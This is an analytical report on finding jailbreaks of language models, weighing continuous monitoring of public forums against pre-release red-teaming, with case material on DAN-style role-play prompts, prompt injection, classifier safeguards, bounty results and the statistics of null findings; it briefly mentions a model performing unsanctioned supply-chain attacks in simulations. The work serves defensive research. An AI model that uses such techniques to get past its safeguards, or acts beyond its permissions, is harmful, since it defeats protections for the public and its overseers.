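# Monitoring public attack discovery as an alternative to periodic red-teaming of language models

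## How attacks on language models are found before and after release

A large language model is an AI system that responds to text with text. Companies that offer these models to the public build in safeguards so that the models decline to help with, for example, a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Some users look for ways around the safeguards, and many of them post what works on Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X. To find these attacks, developers have relied mostly on security tests that they run or commission, largely before release. Public-discovery monitoring is a proposed alternative in which defenders continuously collect the posted attacks and try them against their own models. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) proposed the idea in this form in *PrompTrend*, a paper named after the system they built to do this monitoring.

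Anthropic lists several layers of safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026: safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests; access controls; offline monitoring of past use; and safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Suspicious traffic goes to a second language model, which uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. If it does, a weaker model answers in Fable's place on most interfaces. The safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude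 Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

### Why a model can be talked around

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and any attached document in a single stream of text. Gasmi and colleagues point out that the model has trouble telling an authorised command from a manipulative one.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two causes for the failures of safety training, and researchers in 2026 still use this explanation. The first cause is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions helpfully and to be safe, and a request can appeal so strongly to the first aim that the model neglects the second, for example by claiming that the answer is for teaching or research. The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from an enormous amount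 of text but learns refusal from far fewer examples, so it may understand a request in an unusual form, such as an encoding, that its safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues tested the explanation by using both causes to design new attacks on the models of that time.

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to produce output its safeguards were meant to block. Jailbreaks differ greatly in what they unlock. The mildest kind described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) unlocks only requests in a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak, the kind that developers worry about most, is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

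Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" for any case in which a system treats an attacker's content as instructions. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but may be the victim of a hidden instruction. The possible harm depends on what the model can do. A chatbot without tools can only produce forbidden text, whereas an agent connected to files and email can read files, send messages and execute commands.

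Mismatched generalisation also explains why a fix for one wording of an attack may fail against another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that attackers can change the script, characters or language of a request and keep its meaning, which defeats a filter tied to particular words. Training on the offending example teaches the model about that example and similar ones. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination.

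Better repairs target the behaviour behind an attack's wording, but they have drawbacks. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique, and the classifier flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. Anthropic adds that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Gasmi and colleagues write that new variants often appear within days of a patch, but the only support they cite is a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, so the claim is plausible but not well supported.

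### Testing before release

In red-teaming, testers working for or with a model's defenders attack the model to find weaknesses. People once did most of this by hand, which is slow and hard to scale (Raheja, Pochhi and Curie, 2024, *Recent advancements in LLM Red-Teaming*). Researchers therefore began using one language model to write attacks on another, often with a classifier to score the replies. Developers now use both manual and automated red-teaming. Anthropic used attacks from its automated red-teamers to train Fable 5's classifiers, and OpenAI used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks and widen GPT-5.6's safeguards against them.

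The red-teaming of Fable 5 before its release is an example of a large exercise. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

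The meaning of such a result depends on the testers' access to the model. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box access, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, from grey-box access, which adds limited signals such as the probabilities the model assigns to words, and white-box access, which exposes the model's parameters. Testers may also ask for some safeguards to be turned off. Some were off when the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026), though that test examined the model's own conduct rather than jailbreaks. Jailbreak testers can likewise work with safeguards off to measure what a successful jailbreak would release, or with them on to measure how hard it is to achieve one.

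Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports both capability and robustness results. The capability scores come from Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the relevant safeguards lifted for approved partners. On one capability test, ExploitBench, which asks for working exploits of known flaws in a browser component, Fable's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody tries to hide the task in ExploitBench, so this figure doesn't measure how well the safeguards work against disguised attacks. A separate part of the card on robustness covers AISI's tests, an external bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for valid finds), internal red-teaming and tests by other outsiders. Anthropic sums up the evidence by calling its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

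Developers often report the results of such tests as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden output, or as the share that fail. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request the model did not refuse counts as a successful attack, the success rates are 8.5% and 41%. This is a large improvement on one company's test set, but it does not measure how likely a new kind of attack is to succeed.

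Hong and colleagues treat every attack success rate as the result of five choices: the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge that decides what counts as harmful. They ran 20 attacks against 11 models, with nine defences and three automated judges. A low rate sometimes meant that the model had failed to carry out a garbled request rather than refused it. One judge scored identical outputs differently depending on how the target behaviour was described. Success rates from different laboratories are therefore not comparable unless all five choices match.

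Outside testers also need the developer's consent. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI had no part in that model's pre-release evaluation, the first time it had been left out for an Anthropic model. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) extended the report to new OpenAI models.

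Periodic assessment tests a model's security at set points, and each result applies to the date of the test. Its main form is red-teaming before release, but others can repeat the exercise on a model already in use. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, did so in July 2026 for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably. A reliable jailbreak of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held. The latter two have since had successors that the July result does not cover, including GPT-6 Astra and, in November, the model in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

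### What defenders can learn after release

Once a model is released, far more people try to break it than any developer could hire to test it. Defenders have three main ways of learning what those people find.

Public-discovery monitoring is the continuous collection and testing of attacks that people post in online communities. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A monitoring team's job is to find such claims, within hours if it is quick. The team would then have to reproduce the attack and decide whether the safeguards were supposed to stop the output, which the hacker and Anthropic disagreed about.

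In traffic monitoring, a provider analyzes the prompts and outputs passing through its own service. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, which it says is for studying and mitigating jailbreaks. Traffic can contain attacks that nobody posts publicly. Only the provider has all the traffic, so a hospital or bank that buys access to a model sees at most its own share.

Solicited reporting means inviting outsiders to submit attacks. At the end of June, Anthropic opened a bug-bounty programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and announced a team to monitor its key submission channels around the clock. By then, one jailbreak had already reached the company indirectly, through the US government, which had learned of the Amazon researchers' report. The government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, three days after launch, and Anthropic suspended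 access for all users. It says it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak at that stage. Access returned on 1 July.

Advocates of public-discovery monitoring call it "socio-technical", and the social part is new. A technical record of an attack includes the technique it uses and how often it works on which model. A socio-technical record adds where the attack appeared, how many people adopted it, how they changed it and whether it still worked after the next update. Gasmi and colleagues object that attack success rate omits this social information, which helps determine whether an attack remains a curiosity or becomes a common threat. If two attacks each work one time in ten, but one is only in a single tester's notes while thousands of people are sharing the other, a defender with time to fix only one has good reason to choose the second. Popularity is still a poor measure of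 harm, since a widely copied prompt may produce only information that a search engine would also supply.

### Coverage, timeliness and cost

Three measures allow a comparison between these methods and periodic assessment.

A method's coverage is the share of workable attacks on a model that it finds. Coverage can't be calculated because nobody knows how many attacks would work. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, which would mean that every model has at least one workable attack, but this doesn't show how many there are. In practice, researchers can only compare which attacks each method finds.

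Timeliness is the length of the exposure window, from the first working use of an attack until a fix takes effect. This window includes the time defenders take to learn of the attack, confirm it, and build and release a fix. Faster discovery shortens only the first of these stages. If confirmation and repair take a month, spotting an attack on day one instead of day four shortens the window only slightly. Red-teaming can prevent any exposure to an attack if it finds the attack and developers fix it before release.

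Securing a model takes money and labour, and it has side effects for users who never attacked anything. For Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on safeguards. It also widened the safety margin, knowing that more harmless requests would fail. Anthropic admits that the 30-day retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

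The dispute is over whether monitoring should replace periodic assessment, lead it or supplement it. Replacement would move the budget for scheduled tests to continuous monitoring. If monitoring led, the tests would continue, but attacks found by outside communities would determine what testers try and when. If it were a supplement, the developer would still decide what to test, and monitoring would cover the periods between tests. Replacement is difficult before a model's release because outsiders cannot post attacks on a model they have never used. Attacks on earlier models may still work, but a developer who relied on them alone would leave the first search for new attacks to the public, after launch.

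## The case for watching public communities continuously

Gasmi and colleagues argue that a company that relies on professional testers learns of a new attack only after it has become common. The testers work in controlled settings, often from fixed lists of test prompts, while thousands of users improve on each other's attempts online. If the company watched these online communities, it could see attacks while people were still developing them and focus its repairs on those that were spreading.

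In their introduction, Gasmi and colleagues write that observing communities can "complement traditional security assessment approaches", so they are not quite calling for testing to stop. They are harsher in their conclusion, where they argue that assessments made at a single point in time cannot keep up.

The paper gives four arguments for this position. Its own dataset cannot settle them, because it contains 198 attacks collected between January and May 2025 and does not track any of them over time. Much of the paper's evidence comes from an earlier study of prompts from 2023.

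### The "Do Anything Now" study

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, first systematically studied the jailbreak prompts that ordinary users share. They collected 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 from 14 sources: three subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mainly by users' own labels, such as a "Jailbreak" tag, and checked the Reddit and Discord prompts by hand.

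Those jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. About 79% of the accounts shared a jailbreak only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving prompts for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The busiest account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days, and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

The paper also counts 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similarly worded prompts rather than groups of people. Shen and colleagues compared the wording of each pair of prompts, linked the pairs whose similarity was above a threshold, and used an algorithm to sort the linked prompts into clusters. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters involved two accounts and lasted 42 days on average. The larger clusters involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days on average.

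To test the prompts, the researchers took five from each of the 11 largest clusters and combined them with 390 forbidden questions, asking each question five times. On GPT-3.5 the average attack success rate was 68.5%, but the model also answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak. This baseline was high because the model readily answered questions on topics such as political lobbying and legal advice. Questions about illegal activity show the effect more clearly, since the jailbreaks raised the success rate from 5% to 52% on average, and the best prompt raised it to 100%.

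The study is named after the best-known attack in its collection, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), which asks the model to play a character who does not have to follow the developer's rules. The earliest example in the data appeared on 8 January 2023 in a subreddit for sharing prompts. A month later, variants began to appear in other subreddits and on Discord. Users then wrote longer prompts that combined role play with other techniques, such as pretending to have special privileges. In four of the 11 largest clusters, "DAN" is among the ten most characteristic keywords.

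The cluster of original DAN prompts stopped spreading in October 2023, possibly because of OpenAI's fixes, but the approach remained in use. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses labelled attack conversations in which DAN was the most effective combined strategy, with a success rate of 31.8%. That ranking excludes one task on which all kinds of attacks succeeded unusually often.

The places where people share jailbreaks have changed more than the techniques. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found. From September, more than three quarters came from prompt-aggregation websites such as FlowGPT, where users upload prompts for others to reuse. The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members at the time of the study and over 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).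 Many of its users moved to Discord. X announced terms of service that forbid jailbreaking from January 2026.

In IT Brew's more recent *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of the threat-intelligence company Open Measures says that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. Aliapoulios adds that they promote them on X, but calls that part a subjective interpretation. Anyone who built a monitor around the sources of 2023 would have had to rebuild it at least twice.

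### Attacks circulate before tests include them

The argument about timing is that people post working attacks weeks or months before formal security assessments include them, and a defender who reads the posts can act on them, so watching the communities would shorten the time that models are exposed.

Gasmi and colleagues cite the study by Shen and colleagues for the "weeks or months". That study measured a delay between platforms, finding that prompts reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. It did not compare the date of a post with the date of a security test. Gasmi and colleagues cite Reddit's home page for the claim that attacks often originate in online communities.

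Publication dates give a rough comparison between public communities and researchers. DAN was on Reddit by January 2023. Wei and colleagues published their analysis of failed safety training in July of that year, and Shen and colleagues published their study in August. Half a year is a long lead over published research, but OpenAI's own testers may have known about DAN within days and published nothing.

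The length of time the attacks kept working is better evidence. Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts against three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Of the five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the earliest had been online for over 240 days. Attacks that anyone could read on Reddit therefore kept working for months. This supports the case for monitoring only if OpenAI hadn't noticed the attacks. If the company knew about them and had no good fix, it would have learned nothing new from monitoring.

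The cluster of prompts that Shen and colleagues labelled "Anarchy" took 142 days to reach Reddit from Discord, apparently because the people sharing them had asked others to keep them off public platforms to avoid detection. A defender reading the right Discord server would have seen them more than four months before one who read only Reddit. But the posters were trying to keep defenders out, and the servers in the study admitted people only by invitation link.

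Later evidence makes it plausible that public communities discover attacks early, but does not measure this. *Flash Report*, from the security company ZeroFox, records a post about Claude Fable 5 on a dark-web forum on 10 June 2026, the day after the model's release, but calls the jailbreaks discussed "alleged". AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* offers a reason why real jailbreaks might become public first: outsiders often have no way to report them to the developer, and most existing channels require broad non-disclosure agreements. In those cases, a forum may be the only place to report one.

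### A test result ages

Providers keep updating their models and users keep changing their attacks, so a test result becomes less informative over time. Gasmi and colleagues conclude that defenders need a continuous supply of new evidence.

The 2023 data support the premise about models well. Someone who had tested GPT-3.5 in June would have greatly overestimated how vulnerable the November version was. The improvement was also fragile. The best prompt from the large clusters succeeded 47.7% of the time on the November version, but 85.7% after Shen and colleagues slightly reworded it.

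Expert testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found changes of similar size two years later. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time they needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although they still eventually broke every system.

How fast the attacks themselves change is less certain. Gasmi and colleagues write that benchmarks become obsolete within months, but the paper they cite is about detectors of machine-written text. They also claim that new variants appear within days of a patch, but their only source is the LessWrong essay mentioned earlier. They designed their system to retest each attack after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which would have provided evidence on this point, but they had not run the retests when they published.

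In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) reject the usual picture of an escalating arms race. They collected about 2.2 million chatbot conversations and measured the complexity of users' messages in a large sample, using features such as length, vocabulary and predictability. In the one dataset that covered a long enough period, users' messages became neither more complex nor more toxic. The models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way.

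By contrast, Bitsight, which sells threat intelligence, saw users move beyond fixed prompts to automatic retries, tests on several models and repeatable workflows in its research from July 2025 to July 2026. The two findings are compatible, since a person can send the same simple message to five models a hundred times without making it more complex. Bitsight has a commercial interest in reporting a growing threat, but its observations are about two years newer than the conversations Creo and colleagues studied.

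Even if both premises are true, they do not show that a provider should watch public communities continuously. A provider can deal with changes to its own model by rerunning its existing tests at every update. It needs an outside source only for attacks that are new to it. Public communities, hired testers and bug bounties can all supply these, and the argument that test results age does not favour any one of them.

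### Thousands of users refine an attack

Members of a large forum outnumber a company's testers, and they also try each other's prompts, report the results and combine ideas. Gasmi and colleagues conclude from this that communities often produce sophisticated attacks that individual researchers would not develop. They cite a 2018 article on collaboration against malware in support, published four years before ChatGPT.

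There is some direct evidence that attackers learn from one another. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with dozens of people who try to make language models fail. It describes the activity as manual, non-malicious and highly dependent on team effort.

There is less evidence for the "thousands." In the 2023 data, 632 of the 803 accounts shared a jailbreak only once, and the sustained work came from 28. Most people who post about chatbots do so rarely anyway. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counts 89,346 people who posted in Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, with a median of one post each, and only 32 who posted more than 50 times. It would be more defensible to argue that a few dozen people persistently invent jailbreaks and a large audience tests them for free. Shen and colleagues did observe such testing, as comments under jailbreak posts often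 focused on whether the prompt worked.

The prompts that people copied and reworked most succeeded only slightly more often than obscure ones, so all this effort may have done little to improve the attacks. The average success rate on the March version of GPT-3.5 was 68.5% for the 11 largest clusters and 64.4% for 129 prompts drawn at random from the rest. Users also kept making their prompts longer, but longer prompts did not reliably succeed more often. After OpenAI's changes in November 2023, three of the obscure prompts still worked more than 80% of the time, while the best prompt from the large clusters had fallen to 47.7%. Perhaps OpenAI had concentrated on the popular prompts, in which case widespread sharing shortened their useful life.

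Creo and colleagues go further and propose a limit on what users can devise. In their data, jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, even in what they call advanced communities. I don't think this is a good measure of skill, because a simple attack can be very effective. They also counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak when both the user's and the model's messages scored as toxic, so a polite exchange that ended in usable instructions for a weapon could count as normal. Their advanced communities were participants in red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference and users of a site for sharing chats, so we can't infer much about dedicated jailbreak forums from the data.

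Small expert teams can produce strong attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, chosen to be realistic, from Anthropic's bug bounty, red-teamers at the British and American government institutes, and academic papers. Most came from experienced red-teamers, and none of the sources was a public forum. The paper did not compare these attacks with forum prompts, so the forums may have had better ones. Still, the selection is some evidence that defenders don't need a crowd to find attacks that work on current safeguards.

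### Uptake decides which attacks do harm

An attack's success rate doesn't measure how many people use it. If uptake largely decides how much harm an attack does, a defender who ranks attacks by success rate alone may fix the wrong ones first. Gasmi and colleagues conclude that defenders have to watch the places where attacks spread.

The key premise is that social factors "often predict real-world exploitation better than technical sophistication alone". The source cited for it is a 2012 article on behavioural science and cyber security, which cannot have tested the claim on language models.

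Shen and colleagues did not measure harm either. They found that larger clusters reached more platforms and lasted longer, and suggested that users pass on what works. Votes on JailbreakChat, a site that collected jailbreaks until 2024, may also indicate what works. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats a prompt's upvotes minus its downvotes as a signal of its success over time. But this kind of popularity mostly reflects users' estimates of the success rate, which a defender can measure directly. It can also mislead, since 16 of the 129 obscure prompts in the 2023 study succeeded more than 95% of the time.

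The clearest support comes from image generators. At the end of December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, were producing sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The detection company Copyleaks, cited by Indicator, estimated that about one such image per minute appeared in the stream it observed, and called that estimate conservative. That month The Star (2025) reported on tests by the magazine WIRED in which basic English prompts were enough to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini deepfakes. As the argument predicts, the harm came from many people making simple requests. But many of these requests met so little resistance that there was hardly an attack to discover, and the evidence concerns pictures rather than text.

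Criminal services have since found another way to spread a jailbreak. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a commercial hacking tool that a Russian-speaking developer built on jailbroken Claude models. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that resells jailbroken access to Grok on the open web. One working jailbreak can serve every customer of these services, and the customers never need to see the prompt. Gasmi and colleagues are right that distribution matters, but reposts and upvotes would not reveal this kind of distribution. They expect the most sophisticated attacks to stay in criminal forums or state-sponsored programmes, outside the public channels that their system monitors.

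## The case for testing before release

A monitoring team can only find an attack that someone else has already discovered. By the time the team reads a post, its author and first readers may have used the attack. Supporters of testing before release therefore argue that monitoring can limit harm but cannot prevent the first case of it. Finding the same attack in testing gives the developer time to fix it before outsiders can use the model.

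Many people who post jailbreaks only want to show that they work, so a fast fix can still come before any harm. The case for testing before release is strongest where a single success could be disastrous. A provider can tolerate a few hundred phishing emails before it blocks the technique behind them, but not one usable recipe for a pathogen.

### Open-weight models

The argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call these releases one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release. After release, the developer no longer sees who uses the model or for what. Monitors might still spot a new attack on Reddit, but a corrected version would help only the people who chose to install it. Tse and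 colleagues conclude that open models should trigger extra precautions at lower levels of capability than closed ones.

Users of an open model often don't need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model to comply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. Testing an open model before release is therefore useful mainly for measuring what it can do without safeguards. OpenAI assessed how well gpt-oss-120b resisted tampering before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of practical knowledge about biological risks, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open-weight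 models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same, which suggests that in this area the release added little to what people could already download.

These tests can also miss problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for worst-case assessments that include malicious fine-tuning, but says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may be able to use an open model to find flaws in similar closed ones, so a mistake in testing an open model can also affect other developers.

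### Access, secrecy and the release date

Members of the public attack the finished product, but testers who work with the developer can get much more access. The AI Security Institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic says it gave outside evaluators of Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September 2026, versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

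Anthropic tested the model underlying Fable 5 with the safeguards off, which shows what a jailbreak would unlock. The model fell into the lower of the company's two tiers of cyber risk, but its scores were high enough that Anthropic released Fable 5 with added safeguards against offensive use. Forum posts could not have provided this evidence before launch.

Testers can also look for dangers that people have good reason not to post about. From May to August 2025, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI worked with AISI researchers to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from giving step-by-step help with biological misuse. Someone who obtained such help and meant to use it would keep quiet, and a responsible person would tell the developer privately. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) acknowledges that red-teaming can itself produce information that enables misuse,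 but a small team can keep its results confidential more easily than a forum can.

A developer also has to decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards. At that point, a monitoring team has only attacks on older models. Anthropic uses outside evaluators' results in its launch decisions, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists help with deployment decisions among the benefits of the institute's work.

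### How testers attacked Claude Fable 5

Before it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic set testers tasks such as exploiting a software flaw, writing ransomware or compromising a target system. It chose tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Anthropic reports these results in its system card:

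| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours by 5 June | No universal jailbreak; two that each unlocked one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, which sometimes extended to several steps of an agent's work; no reliable completion of long tasks |
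| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack to the launch version, about five more on another technique | One exploit of a Firefox flaw and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; no completed task |
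| Unnamed partner | Launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | Single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | Fable 5 complied with none |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

Both successes in the public bounty were on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. Anthropic advises caution about the bounties because participants could not query the model through software, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. It adds that verification requirements and a short schedule limited the number of attempts in the private bounty.

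AISI needed only hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. Taken with the public bounty's result, this suggests that a few experts with good access can tell a developer things that a crowd does not. The two results don't show how much better AISI's testers were, because the bounty had a different target and different tasks.

Anthropic released the model before AISI had finished testing it, knowing that a partial jailbreak existed. The company accepted imperfect safeguards, expecting its classifiers to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks calls such safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades" because the capability remains in the model. Anthropic's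 plan therefore depended partly on learning about attacks after launch, and Amazon researchers found one within days.

### What "none found" shows

A search that finds no jailbreak still gives an upper bound on how often attacks succeed. If every attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We can rule out with 95% confidence any *p* that puts this chance below 5%, because a complete run of failures would then be surprising. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

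The public bounty produced no universal jailbreak in about 100,000 attempts, so the rule would put the success rate below 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. The 2,000 failures in the private bounty give an upper limit of 0.15%, or one in 667. The unnamed partner's 30 public jailbreaks give an upper limit of about 10%, if each counts as one attempt, so other public techniques could still work. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 11 jailbreaks from the company's own catalogue worked on Fable 5 at launch, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8. 0DIN runs a bounty programme and has an interest in showing that jailbreaks persist.

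These limits don't give the probability that a jailbreak exists. Suppose one attempt in 50,000 finds a universal jailbreak. A bounty with 100,000 attempts would have about a 14% chance of finding none, while a million attempts after launch would find about 20. Attackers need only one, since it may work every time for anyone who has it.

The rule also overstates the evidence from the bounties, because the attempts were not independent. Attackers learn from each block and adjust the next prompt. An average of 36 seconds per attempt (1,000 hours over 100,000 attempts) suggests that many were probably small changes to earlier ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last result, has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing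 over. If the 1,000 hours had been 50 separate 20-hour campaigns, the rule would give a limit of about 6% per campaign. The number of hours is also an estimate. In an earlier bounty, Anthropic calibrated its estimate against the hours participants reported, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says may be too high.

Fixed sets of test prompts have a similar problem, because their writers often produce many versions of one template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results for prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 294 independent ones.

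Testers' attempts also don't represent what attackers will do. Attackers can automate their work, spend months on it and use techniques invented after the tests ended. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs tried it on Fable 5's safeguards and did not find a universal jailbreak, but a test in January could not have included it.

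Kaur compared two widely used sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The attack prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This is weak evidence against the attack sets, because the queries came from ordinary use and attack prompts ought to look different. Comparing the sets with real attacks would be better, but Kaur knows of no large public collection. Monitoring public attack discovery could help to build one, although it would contain only the attacks that people chose to post.

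A few strong attacks can be more informative than thousands of weak ones. Kaur argues that what an attack reveals depends on how much more often it works on unsafe models than on safe ones. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failure reduces the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If it breaks 85% of safe models instead, one failure reduces the odds by only a third. A developer can check the success rate on unsafe models by trying the attack on a model it knows to be weak. Anthropic's automated red-teamer does fairly well on this check, completing 73% of its tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with their default safeguards. Its failures on Fable 5 are therefore meaningful, although most of the tasks are simple and unlike real cyber use, according to Anthropic's announcement, as quoted by SC Media.

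How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator should demand enough evidence to lower the odds that the model is unsafe from 1:1 to 1:100. Suppose a safe model gives harmful answers half as often as an unsafe one. If the unsafe model does so on 1% of prompts, 915 independent prompts without a harmful answer are enough. If it does so on 0.01% of prompts, the regulator needs 92,097. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Fixed tests of this size can give good evidence about common failures but very little about rare, catastrophic ones.

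### Criticisms of red-teaming

Critics object that developers use red-teaming results to make comparisons that the results can't support. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an older study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study used the best of 392 responses for its own attack but only one response for the rival. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The number of attempts also affects headline figures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, the success rate for a single attempt would be about 7%.

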